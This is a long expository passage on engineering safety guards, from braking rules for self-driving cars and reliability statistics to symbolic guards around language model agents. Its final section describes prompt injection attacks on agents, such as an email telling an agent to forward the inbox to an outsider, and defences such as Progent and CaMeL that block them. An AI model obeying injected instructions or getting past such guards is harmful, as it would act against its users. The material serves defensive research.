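A car on a public road is harder to protect, because its safety depends on other people and vehicles, and the checker needs their positions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules that Strauss and Mitsch verified, illustrates the case where the untrusted learned component supplies those positions.

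*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) maps RSS onto Simplex. The automated driving system is the advanced controller. When the car no longer has the safe distance that RSS requires, the decision module switches to the fallback, which is the braking that RSS calls the proper response. The driving system regains control once the distance is safe again with some margin.

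*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* derives RSS from five common-sense rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and a rule to take care where visibility is limited. The goal is for a car never to cause an accident, because avoiding every accident is impossible. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, for example, cannot escape if the cars beside it steer into it.

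The rules also assume limits on what other drivers will do, which determine how cautious the car is. In the earlier example, two cars at 20 metres per second needed a gap of 56.5 metres if the leader could brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. With no limit on the leader's braking, the gap grows to 81.5 metres, the same as the gap needed behind a stationary vehicle. Normal traffic could not flow with such gaps, so the paper recommends that regulators help set the values.

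*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on flat, dry pavement. Suppose ice reduces the braking the follower can rely on from 4 to 1 metre per second squared, while the leader, on a dry patch, can still brake at 8. The required gap is then 238 metres. Keeping that gap on a dry road would be impractical, so the guard has to measure the road's grip as well as the positions of other cars.

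An undetected pedestrian exposes a more serious weakness. She is crossing ahead of a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second. Because she has no speed along the lane, the last term of the RSS formula disappears, leaving

gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b = 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres

with the same reaction time (ρ), acceleration (a) and braking (b) as before. If she is in the local model, the guard begins its response at least 81.5 metres away and the car stops in time.

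If the detector misses her, the nearest object in the model might be a truck 200 metres ahead that is also moving at 20 metres per second. The car needs only 56.5 metres behind the truck, so the guard correctly approves every proposal, and the car reaches the pedestrian at full speed. If the detector finds her only at 40 metres, the car covers 20 metres during the reaction time, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared and still hits her at about 9 metres per second.

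RSS checks other road users one at a time and applies the strictest limit that results, which keeps the calculation fast. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, RSS calculates no limit for her and gives no warning, because the remaining limits look normal.

The RSS paper treats sensing as a separate problem and proposes redundant sensors, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. This separation is reasonable, but it makes the car's safety depend on those subsystems being independent, which the proof about following distance does not establish.

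### Eight ways to arrange guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements in which learned perception builds a local model and a learned action part decides what to do. An action guard checks each decision against such a model. A backup guard instead interprets its sensor data by conventional means, as the radar-based emergency brake does.

| Arrangement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
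| No guard | Not assured | Safety depends entirely on learned components |
| Backup guard | Assured | The guard and its inputs are conventional |
| Action guard using the main local model | Not assured | Engineers can verify the guard's logic but not its input |
| Action guard using the main local model, plus backup guard | Assured | The backup guard gives the assurance, and the action guard reduces how often it has to act |
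| Action guard with its own learned perception and local model | Not assured | Nothing compares the two models, so neither confirms the other |
| Different perception systems feeding one local model, plus action guard | Weakly assured | The systems can correct some of each other's errors, but nobody can show how many |
| The same, plus backup guard | Assured | The backup guard gives the assurance, with better grounds for expecting it to act rarely |
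| The same, with several specialised backup guards | Assured | Each guard is conventional, and an assured selector chooses among them |

Every assured arrangement includes a backup guard that uses no learned component, and the "assured" verdict covers only the hazards that this guard can detect and handle. For the geofenced aircraft, those hazards make up the whole safety requirement. For a car, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the guard's coverage needs careful justification, so an arrangement with an emergency brake as its guard is assured against forward collisions and little else.

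The labels describe what engineers can demonstrate, which may differ from how safe the system is. An action guard with its own learned perception will probably catch some pedestrians the main system misses. The guard still counts as unassured because engineers can't show how often both systems miss the same person. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that weak assurance might correspond to a failure rate of about 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁹ for strong assurance.

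Groups of different perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but the benefit is hard to estimate in a particular case because some scenes are hard for every system. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which then dragged them for several yards. Probably no test set included a pedestrian in that position, and a second network trained on similar data could easily have made the same mistake.

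Combining several perception systems can also introduce errors. The Uber car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but it switched priority among them, which contributed to the unstable classification. A second system can avoid some of these errors by doing a simpler job. It can detect objects without distinguishing pedestrians from bicycles, and put a generous safety box around each. Such a system might well be more dependable, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this difficult to prove.

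For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby favour perception that starts from the local model and predicts what the sensors should detect next. The system treats a large prediction error as a sign that the model is wrong. If a vehicle it has been tracking for some time suddenly disappears, the system could infer that something undetected, such as a white truck against clouds, is blocking the view. It could then add the truck to the model and change lanes. This gives the system a continuous check on its own model, which RSS lacks. But the check can't reveal a pedestrian whom the model doesn't predict and the sensors don't detect, and Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for it.

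### What an intervention costs

Backup guards are easier to justify than learned perception because they do less, but this also often makes them unpleasant to use. One example is automatic emergency braking, which a US rule will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found current systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a US study that used 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents by human drivers. Some hazards don't involve a collision, and emergency braking doesn't prevent these. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

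Even a low false alarm rate can be intolerable, because a guard checks so often. A guard that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check in a million will brake without cause about once every 28 hours of driving. Engineers could require three alarms in a row, which would make false alarms far rarer if their causes didn't persist from one check to the next. But this adds 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 20 metres per second, to every genuine emergency stop. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking was a compromise of this kind, and it added 20 metres to the stopping distance.

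Even a correct intervention can have drawbacks. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that proper responses may be quite harsh, which reduces comfort and fuel efficiency. The guard can also affect the car's performance without intervening, because the main driving system may reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre that would probably trigger the emergency brake.

Giving the learned component information about the guard can reduce these losses. In Neural Simplex, a variant that Bansal and colleagues describe, the safe controller sends limited information to the advanced controller to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. This doesn't weaken the safety argument, because the guard still doesn't rely on anything the learned component produces.

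### Several layers, as in a nuclear plant

Nuclear power stations face the same problem, since an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. They usually have three layers. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently. The limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of a safe range, and keeps the plant running. The shutdown system stops the reactor if a safety limit is breached. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's very strict safety target, while the limitation system contributes to safety by making shutdowns rare.

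In cars, the second learned system that Bloomfield and Rushby would place between the main system and the emergency brake has a similar job. In their example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstruction at close range and brake hard. The middle system also treats the object as an unidentified obstruction, but it detects the object earlier and has the car change lanes "just in case".

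Suppose the emergency brake would otherwise act once every 1,000 kilometres, and the middle system makes 95% of those interventions unnecessary. The brake then acts once every 20,000 kilometres. If the engineers were too optimistic and the true figure is 90%, it acts once every 10,000 kilometres. The more frequent braking will make passengers less comfortable, but the protection against forward collisions is the same.

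The middle system needs stronger evidence for hazards that the emergency brake can't prevent. If the brake can't prevent sideways collisions at intersections, for example, the middle system is the last protection against them, and the safety argument has to rely on it much more. A nuclear plant avoids this problem because its shutdown system handles a well-understood set of dangers and can bring the plant to a safe state. For a car, engineers would have to show which hazards the emergency brake covers before they could accept weak evidence for the middle system.

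### Guards for narrow conditions

Engineers can extend that coverage and reduce false alarms by building several guards and using each only where it works well. Koopman, Osyk and Weast propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, called micro-ODDs, whose physical conditions vary so little that engineers can prove each region safe. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to backup guards. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a camera with conventional image processing could look further ahead on a highway and slow the car gently.

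If all these guards were active at once, their false alarms would add up, so a selector has to identify the current conditions and enable the right guard. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expected that the selector would probably need machine learning. That would put a learned component back into the last layer of protection. In their 2025 report, they consider it conceivable that a conventional selector would be enough.

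If the selector classifies an icy road as dry, the guard will enforce a distance of 56.5 metres when the car needs 238, by the earlier calculation. Engineers can limit this risk by making the selector choose the strictest guard whenever its confidence is low, but if this happens often, the car will return to the slow driving and needless interventions that the specialised guards were meant to avoid. Still, recognising ice or a highway is a much narrower task than recognising everything on the road, and a temperature sensor or a map can help with it.

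### Cheaper proofs for guard code

Using several specialised guards means more code to verify, which until recently was a strong reason to keep guards few and small. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

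The proofs cover 239 entry points that developers use for automated testing. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A week later, Leip announced a proof that covers a program's whole execution on the more common x86 processors (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). Human experts guided the AI models in that project. Both projects worked on compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

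A language model can write a proof without anyone having to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. As with the geofenced aircraft, a conventional component decides whether to accept what an untrusted one proposes. This works unusually well for proofs because the checker receives the complete proof and doesn't depend on perception.

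A guard must brake whenever the gap is too small, which is a stronger property than the absence of crashes. Engineers have to state this requirement precisely before anyone can prove that the guard meets it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions.

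One of those assumptions is that perception is accurate. An engineer could now obtain, at modest cost, a proof that the compiled guard responds correctly whenever the local model contains a pedestrian within 81.5 metres. If the detector misses her, the car hits her even though the theorem is true. Cheaper proofs don't solve this problem, because there is still no formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The savings are therefore greatest for guards with conventional inputs, such as the aircraft's navigation system or a car's radar. Engineers can now afford to verify more of these guards, and larger ones.

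## How low a failure rate can be shown

A proof about a guard's code can cover every input, but engineers have to judge a learned component by counting its failures in tests, and often there are none. A detector that passes every test still has an unknown failure rate, and the tests only limit how high that rate is likely to be.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials don't influence one another. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure in n trials as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n trials without a failure would happen only 5% of the time:

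(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

A hundred trials without a failure support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, as in the simulated braking tests, and 3,000 support a bound of one in 1,000. Showing the refund agent's rate of one wrong refund in 10,000 requests would take 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

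The same rule gives the distance self-driving cars would have to cover to show that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Certified Control* (2021) gives this distance as 275 million miles without a death, which bounds the rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The rule holds only if test cases occur with the same frequencies as in real use and someone judges each result correctly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) adds that successive decisions by software in a moving car may depend on one another, so independence is at best an approximation, as it is for successive camera frames.

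### One failure in a billion hours

Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains this figure with an example fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of these 100 failures should happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

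The zero-failure rule requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

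Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

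After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000.

Fixing faults as they appear is too slow a way to reach very low failure rates, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from each repair using failure data from six programs. They estimated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years just to find the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the aviation target.

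Cars present much the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a car ten times safer than US drivers would cause about one death per billion miles, and that showing this would take 3 billion miles without a death. Even a car that safe may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there cause about ten times as many.

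### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft meet their target partly because of testing and partly because engineers examine how the software works and check it against its specification. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of this checking. They trace the accidents to wrong or incomplete requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

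Conservative Bayesian inference combines this kind of confidence with test results. Let θ be the engineers' probability, before testing, that the design has no faults. If it does have faults, it fails with some unknown probability p in each hour. After n hours without failure, the chance of surviving another m is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Since p is unknown, the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. With θ at 95%, after n hours without failure, the chance of another n hours without failure is at least 98.7%, and the chance of another 10n is at least 96.4%. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chances are 50% and 9%.

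Most of this confidence comes from θ. Even without testing, a 95% belief that the design is free of faults implies at least a 95% chance that it never fails, and the n hours of testing raise this only slightly. If the engineers can't justify their 95%, the result has no value.

If the software certainly has some faults, correlation between tests may explain a very long run of successes better than a low failure rate does, so the run can eventually reduce confidence in a bound on the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this doesn't happen if the software might have no faults.

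Nobody can credibly claim a 95% chance that a large neural network has no faults, so the method helps mainly with guards. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car.

Versions of the method with weaker priors require only confidence that the failure rate is low. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies one to a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. An assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

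After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence in that claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds less and less. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The software stays the same in the example, and the paper leaves updates to future work, so engineers can't use these figures to determine how much of the evidence still applies after they retrain a network.

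### Bootstrapping from early operation

A new system can enter service before there is evidence for its whole lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby describe bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supplies the evidence for a longer one. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of use, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year, given strong prior confidence and the tenfold multiplier.

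Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Without prior confidence, the chance of running another 100,000 hours without a failure is only 9% after 10,000 failure-free hours, so the first users would effectively be test subjects. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified confidence in the design, but points out that early users still face a higher risk.

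With θ at 95%, the chance of a failure in the first 100,000 hours could be as high as 3.6%, or about 3.6 in 10 million per hour. After a total of 110,000 hours without a failure, the same 3.6% limit applies to the next 1.1 million hours, so the limit per hour is 11 times lower.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable and experience only reduces the estimated risk. Their argument is good for a system with a well-understood design but much weaker for a car that depends on learned perception, because the prior confidence is missing and pedestrians share the early risk without agreeing to it.

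### Why two failure rates can't be multiplied

Adding a second component may be an easier way to reach a low failure rate, but the two components' failure rates can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. With independent failures, two perception systems that each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters would both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million.

Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one system makes a failure by the other more likely. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for the probability that both fail:

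P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each system fails on a given input, and the covariance measures how much they rise and fall together. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, each system independently fails in half of the hard scenes, and neither fails in any other scene. Each then has a failure rate of one in 2,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 4 million, but the true rate is one in 4,000, a thousand times as high.

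John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs fail independently by running 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but several failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli cite this result and explain why no practical experiment could establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably see no shared failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the rate of shared failures by a factor of several hundred.

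The October 2023 Cruise accident shows how hard the covariance is to estimate in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that training data might include objects other than people under the wheels, such as traffic cones, so that each network would have to generalise from a cone to a person. The accident involved only one design, so it doesn't show how often different networks would fail together at that step. Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after the accident, probably in part because of its poor initial response.

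### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one kind of pair. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed it was free of faults. Its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on a randomly drawn occasion when it has to act, had to be at most one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

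Call the primary A and the simple system B. B is perfect if it would never fail in a critical way, however long it operated. Let p_A be A's probability of failure on demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The theorem states that

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

A and B can both fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. The proof pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that both fail is then the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, and these two events are independent once p_A and p_B are known. A's failure may be evidence that this demand is hard, but B's perfection is a property of the whole design and doesn't change from one demand to the next.

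If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a one-in-100 chance that B is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000. Engineers can support the first number with about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the second by keeping B simple, analysing it and formally proving that it meets its specification. A proof can make imperfection much less likely but can't rule it out, because the specification may be wrong.

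In practice, engineers have only estimates of p_A and p_B, and one mistake can make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C at one in 100,000, the bound in the example doubles to about two in 100,000. If engineers then improve both estimates to one in 10,000, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound stays at about one in 100,000 because C has not changed. UK nuclear guidance also recommends one in 100,000 as the limit on claims about common faults, since assessors will always have some doubts.

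In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. The same faulty judgement about the computers' health therefore disabled both the fuel control and the independent check on it.

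The theorem covers only failures to act. An imperfect guard can also intervene unnecessarily, at a rate of at most the probability that the guard is imperfect multiplied by its false alarm rate when imperfect. For a car, the rate of unnecessary interventions needs its own limit, because unneeded braking can cause a crash.

### When the guard shares the primary's perception

Suppose that the primary is a learned driving system and the guard is a verified braking rule that reads the same local model. Even if the proof of the rule is flawless, B has to include everything the guard needs to work, including its inputs. Since learned perception will sometimes miss a pedestrian, B is certainly imperfect and p_B is 1. The bound therefore rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the same bound as without the guard.

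A more detailed calculation gives the guard some credit. Suppose perception errors cause eight in ten of the primary's failures, and bad decisions based on a correct model cause the rest. The guard can't prevent any of the first group, but it has only a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect against the second:

0.0008 + 0.0002 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0008

The system now fails about once in 1,250 demands, compared with once in 1,000 without the guard. Perfecting the braking rule would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining failures come from perception.

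Giving the guard its own learned perception would help, but engineers would then need to know the covariance of two imperfect systems. The theorem applies again if the guard uses conventional radar, though only to hazards the radar can detect. Littlewood and Rushby warn that even conventional sensor processing can defeat an otherwise diverse design. They cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by a poor method for filtering false spikes from sensor data.

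### Thin and fat tails

Failure rates also depend on how many different problems cause the failures. Koopman distinguishes thin tails, where rare problems soon run out, from fat tails, where so many kinds of rare problem remain that together they make up a large share of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby think the difficult cases for perception have a fat tail.

In the SOTIF example, the 1,000 unlisted triggers form a fat tail, each causing hazardous behaviour once in 100 million kilometres. A thin-tailed car with the same overall rate might have ten triggers, each active once in a million kilometres. Both cars behave hazardously once in 100,000 kilometres, so engineers can't tell them apart with a short test. But when engineers remove a trigger they have found, the thin-tailed car's rate falls by a tenth of its original value, and the fat-tailed car's by only a thousandth.

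| Distance driven | Share of the risk removed, thin tail | Share of the risk removed, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million km | Over 99.9% | 10% |

The zero-failure rule is valid for both cars, but a fat tail strengthens the case for guards that work without identifying the cause of a failure, such as a brake that reacts to any obstacle.

### Checking a bound in use

Every bound relies on assumptions that may stop being true after release. Safety performance indicators can show when that happens. Johansson and Koopman define them as data-based measures with a threshold for the validity of a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians and should therefore stay at least a metre away from them. Breaches of this margin are much more common than collisions, so they can reveal a problem earlier. Frequent breaches by one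 car may mean its sensors are dirty, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or the safety case. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

An indicator can have the same weakness as a guard. If the car measures the margin with its own perception system, the measurement will leave out pedestrians the system fails to detect. Activations of a conventional emergency brake are a better measure of missed obstacles. In the layered design described earlier, a second learned system was supposed to reduce these activations to one every 20,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives a million kilometres should then record about 50. If it records 100, the second system is less effective than engineers claimed, and they can learn this without waiting for a crash.

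The records also need to show how a safety monitor failed. Salako and Muhammad examined logs that record a monitor's failures but not whether it missed a danger or intervened without need. They found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously. The type of failure is hard to work out afterwards, because a car that stopped safely may not have needed to stop. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on their model of how the car and other road users would have behaved.

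## Symbolic guards around a language model

Apart from the text it shows people, a language model agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. A tool call is much easier to check than a camera image, because it names a function and gives a value for each argument. Conventional code can compare a refund with a limit without any perception. A symbolic guard is code that accepts or blocks tool calls by explicit rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a neural guardrail, in which a second model judges the first one's actions. A neural guardrail is another learned component, so it can make bad actions rarer but can't rule them out.

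### A guard for refunds

In the earlier example, conventional code capped the shop's refund agent at $100 a refund and $5,000 a day. Suppose the shop raises these limits to $200 and $20,000 and adds other conditions. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. The language model reads the email, looks up her orders, and issues a tool call with an order number, an amount of $85 and the reason "arrived damaged". The guard checks the call against five conditions before any money is refunded.

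| Condition | Source of the fact | Holds whatever the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | Authenticated sender address and order database | Yes |
| Delivery was at most 30 days ago | Delivery record | Yes |
| Refunds on the order stay within the price paid and $200 | Payment records | Yes |
| The day's refunds stay within $20,000 | Payment records | Yes |
| The item arrived damaged | The model's reading of the email | No |

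The first four conditions use trusted data, meaning facts from sources the language model cannot alter. The guard takes the order number and the amount from the model but looks up everything else itself, including the account that receives the money.

The proof for the daily total is short. The total is zero at midnight, and the guard pays an amount a only if

total + a ≤ 20,000

It then adds *a* to the total, so every payment leaves the total within the limit. This holds whatever the model does, provided that every refund passes through the guard and that the guard checks and updates the total in one indivisible step. If the check and update were separate, two calls for $150 could both pass when the total stood at $19,800, and the shop would pay out $20,100.

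The damage is a model-derived fact, which reaches the guard only through a learned component's interpretation. The guard can confirm that the call gives damage as the reason, but not that the lamp is broken. If the model gives that reason in every call, the fifth condition blocks nothing, and the guard approves a refund for any recent order whose owner asks for one. With 200 requests a day at up to $200 each, the shop could lose $40,000 a day without the daily limit, which reduces the maximum loss to $20,000.

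The shop could pay only when the courier recorded the damage at delivery or an employee recorded it after inspecting the returned lamp. The guard would then read that trusted record instead of relying on the model's interpretation. But customers would wait longer, and some honest claims would be rejected because no one recorded the damage.

### Rules on single tool calls

Hong and colleagues estimated how many of an agent's rules conventional code can enforce. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no rules precise enough to verify. They then analysed the rules for a customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The medical rules came from language models,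 so they may differ from those a hospital would write.

When the agents received the rules only as instructions, they broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of customer-service runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, which was still too high. Hong and colleagues report that symbolic guards eliminated a large class of these violations, while agents completed as many tasks as before or more. Agents could probably still complete their tasks because a blocked call returns a clear error, which lets them try something else.

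The remaining 26% of requirements mostly depend on interpretation. For example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would also deny it to customers who ask in other words. The refund guard's damage condition presents the same choice between a fact that code can check and the fact the shop cares about.

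*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Suppose a user asks a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop. The next planned step, pouring, triggers a rule that checks whether the target is on a list of objects that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't on the list, so the guard stops the robot.

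Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a benchmark with ten categories of household hazard. Without the rules, the agent carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of the categories, and none in the tenth. With the rules, it carried out none in any category, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took about a millisecond. The rules came from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that the guard reliably enforces them but gives little evidence of how it would handle hazards nobody described. On a real robot, the pouring rule would also depend on a learned detector to tell a laptop from a houseplant.

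Fixed rules have to suit every task, so they are often too loose for any particular one. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give each task its own list of permitted calls and block everything else. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service.
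2. A language model proposes adding permissions to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack. The change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the name, and the model narrows the Slack permission to posts addressed to that name.
4. One of the emails the agent reads contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but it has no permission to send email, so the guard blocks the call.
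5. The agent posts the summary as planned.

An injected instruction could also cause the model that maintains the list to add a permission. Progent therefore compares each new list with the old one, using a solver that settles such logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P permits, a new list P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues use this rule to prove that the agent's permissions can never grow without approval, but the permissions can still be wrong. If a tool returned a false Slack name in step 3, the new list would still be narrower than the old one, so the solver would accept it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

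The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that do office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The test simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. The theorem guarantees nothing in that setting, so the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o wrote the lists. When people reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so these reviews may not take much time.

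### Tracking where data came from

A rule on a single call can check a value but not who chose it. An email address may be perfectly valid and still come from an attacker's message. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, therefore records the source of every value and who may read it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm":

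1. A privileged language model, which sees the request but not the channel, writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract the address, send the message.
2. A conventional interpreter runs the program. It reads the channel and labels the contents untrusted.
3. A quarantined language model, which has no access to tools, extracts the address. The address inherits the untrusted label.
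4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy that forbids untrusted recipients, and blocks the call.

Instructions hidden in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw them. They can change the address, but the label then stops the message. The label also stops the message when the address really is Bob's, and blocking legitimate messages in this way is the main reason such guards make an agent less useful.

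In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without any attacks. It completed 49. In another 22, the program didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model would probably reduce these failures. CaMeL's policies blocked the other 26. A better model can avoid some of these blocks by doing the task another way, but it can't complete a task that requires a forbidden flow of data.

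*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar loss on the banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policies halved the share of tasks completed, to 37.5%. The paper's own system, Randori, completed about twice as many tasks with policies on and resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The paper also found weaknesses in CaMeL's tracking. When a program fails, CaMeL retries outside the interpreter, so it does not record that earlier error messages influenced the new attempt. LLMbda's interpreter comes with a proof that rules out such flaws.

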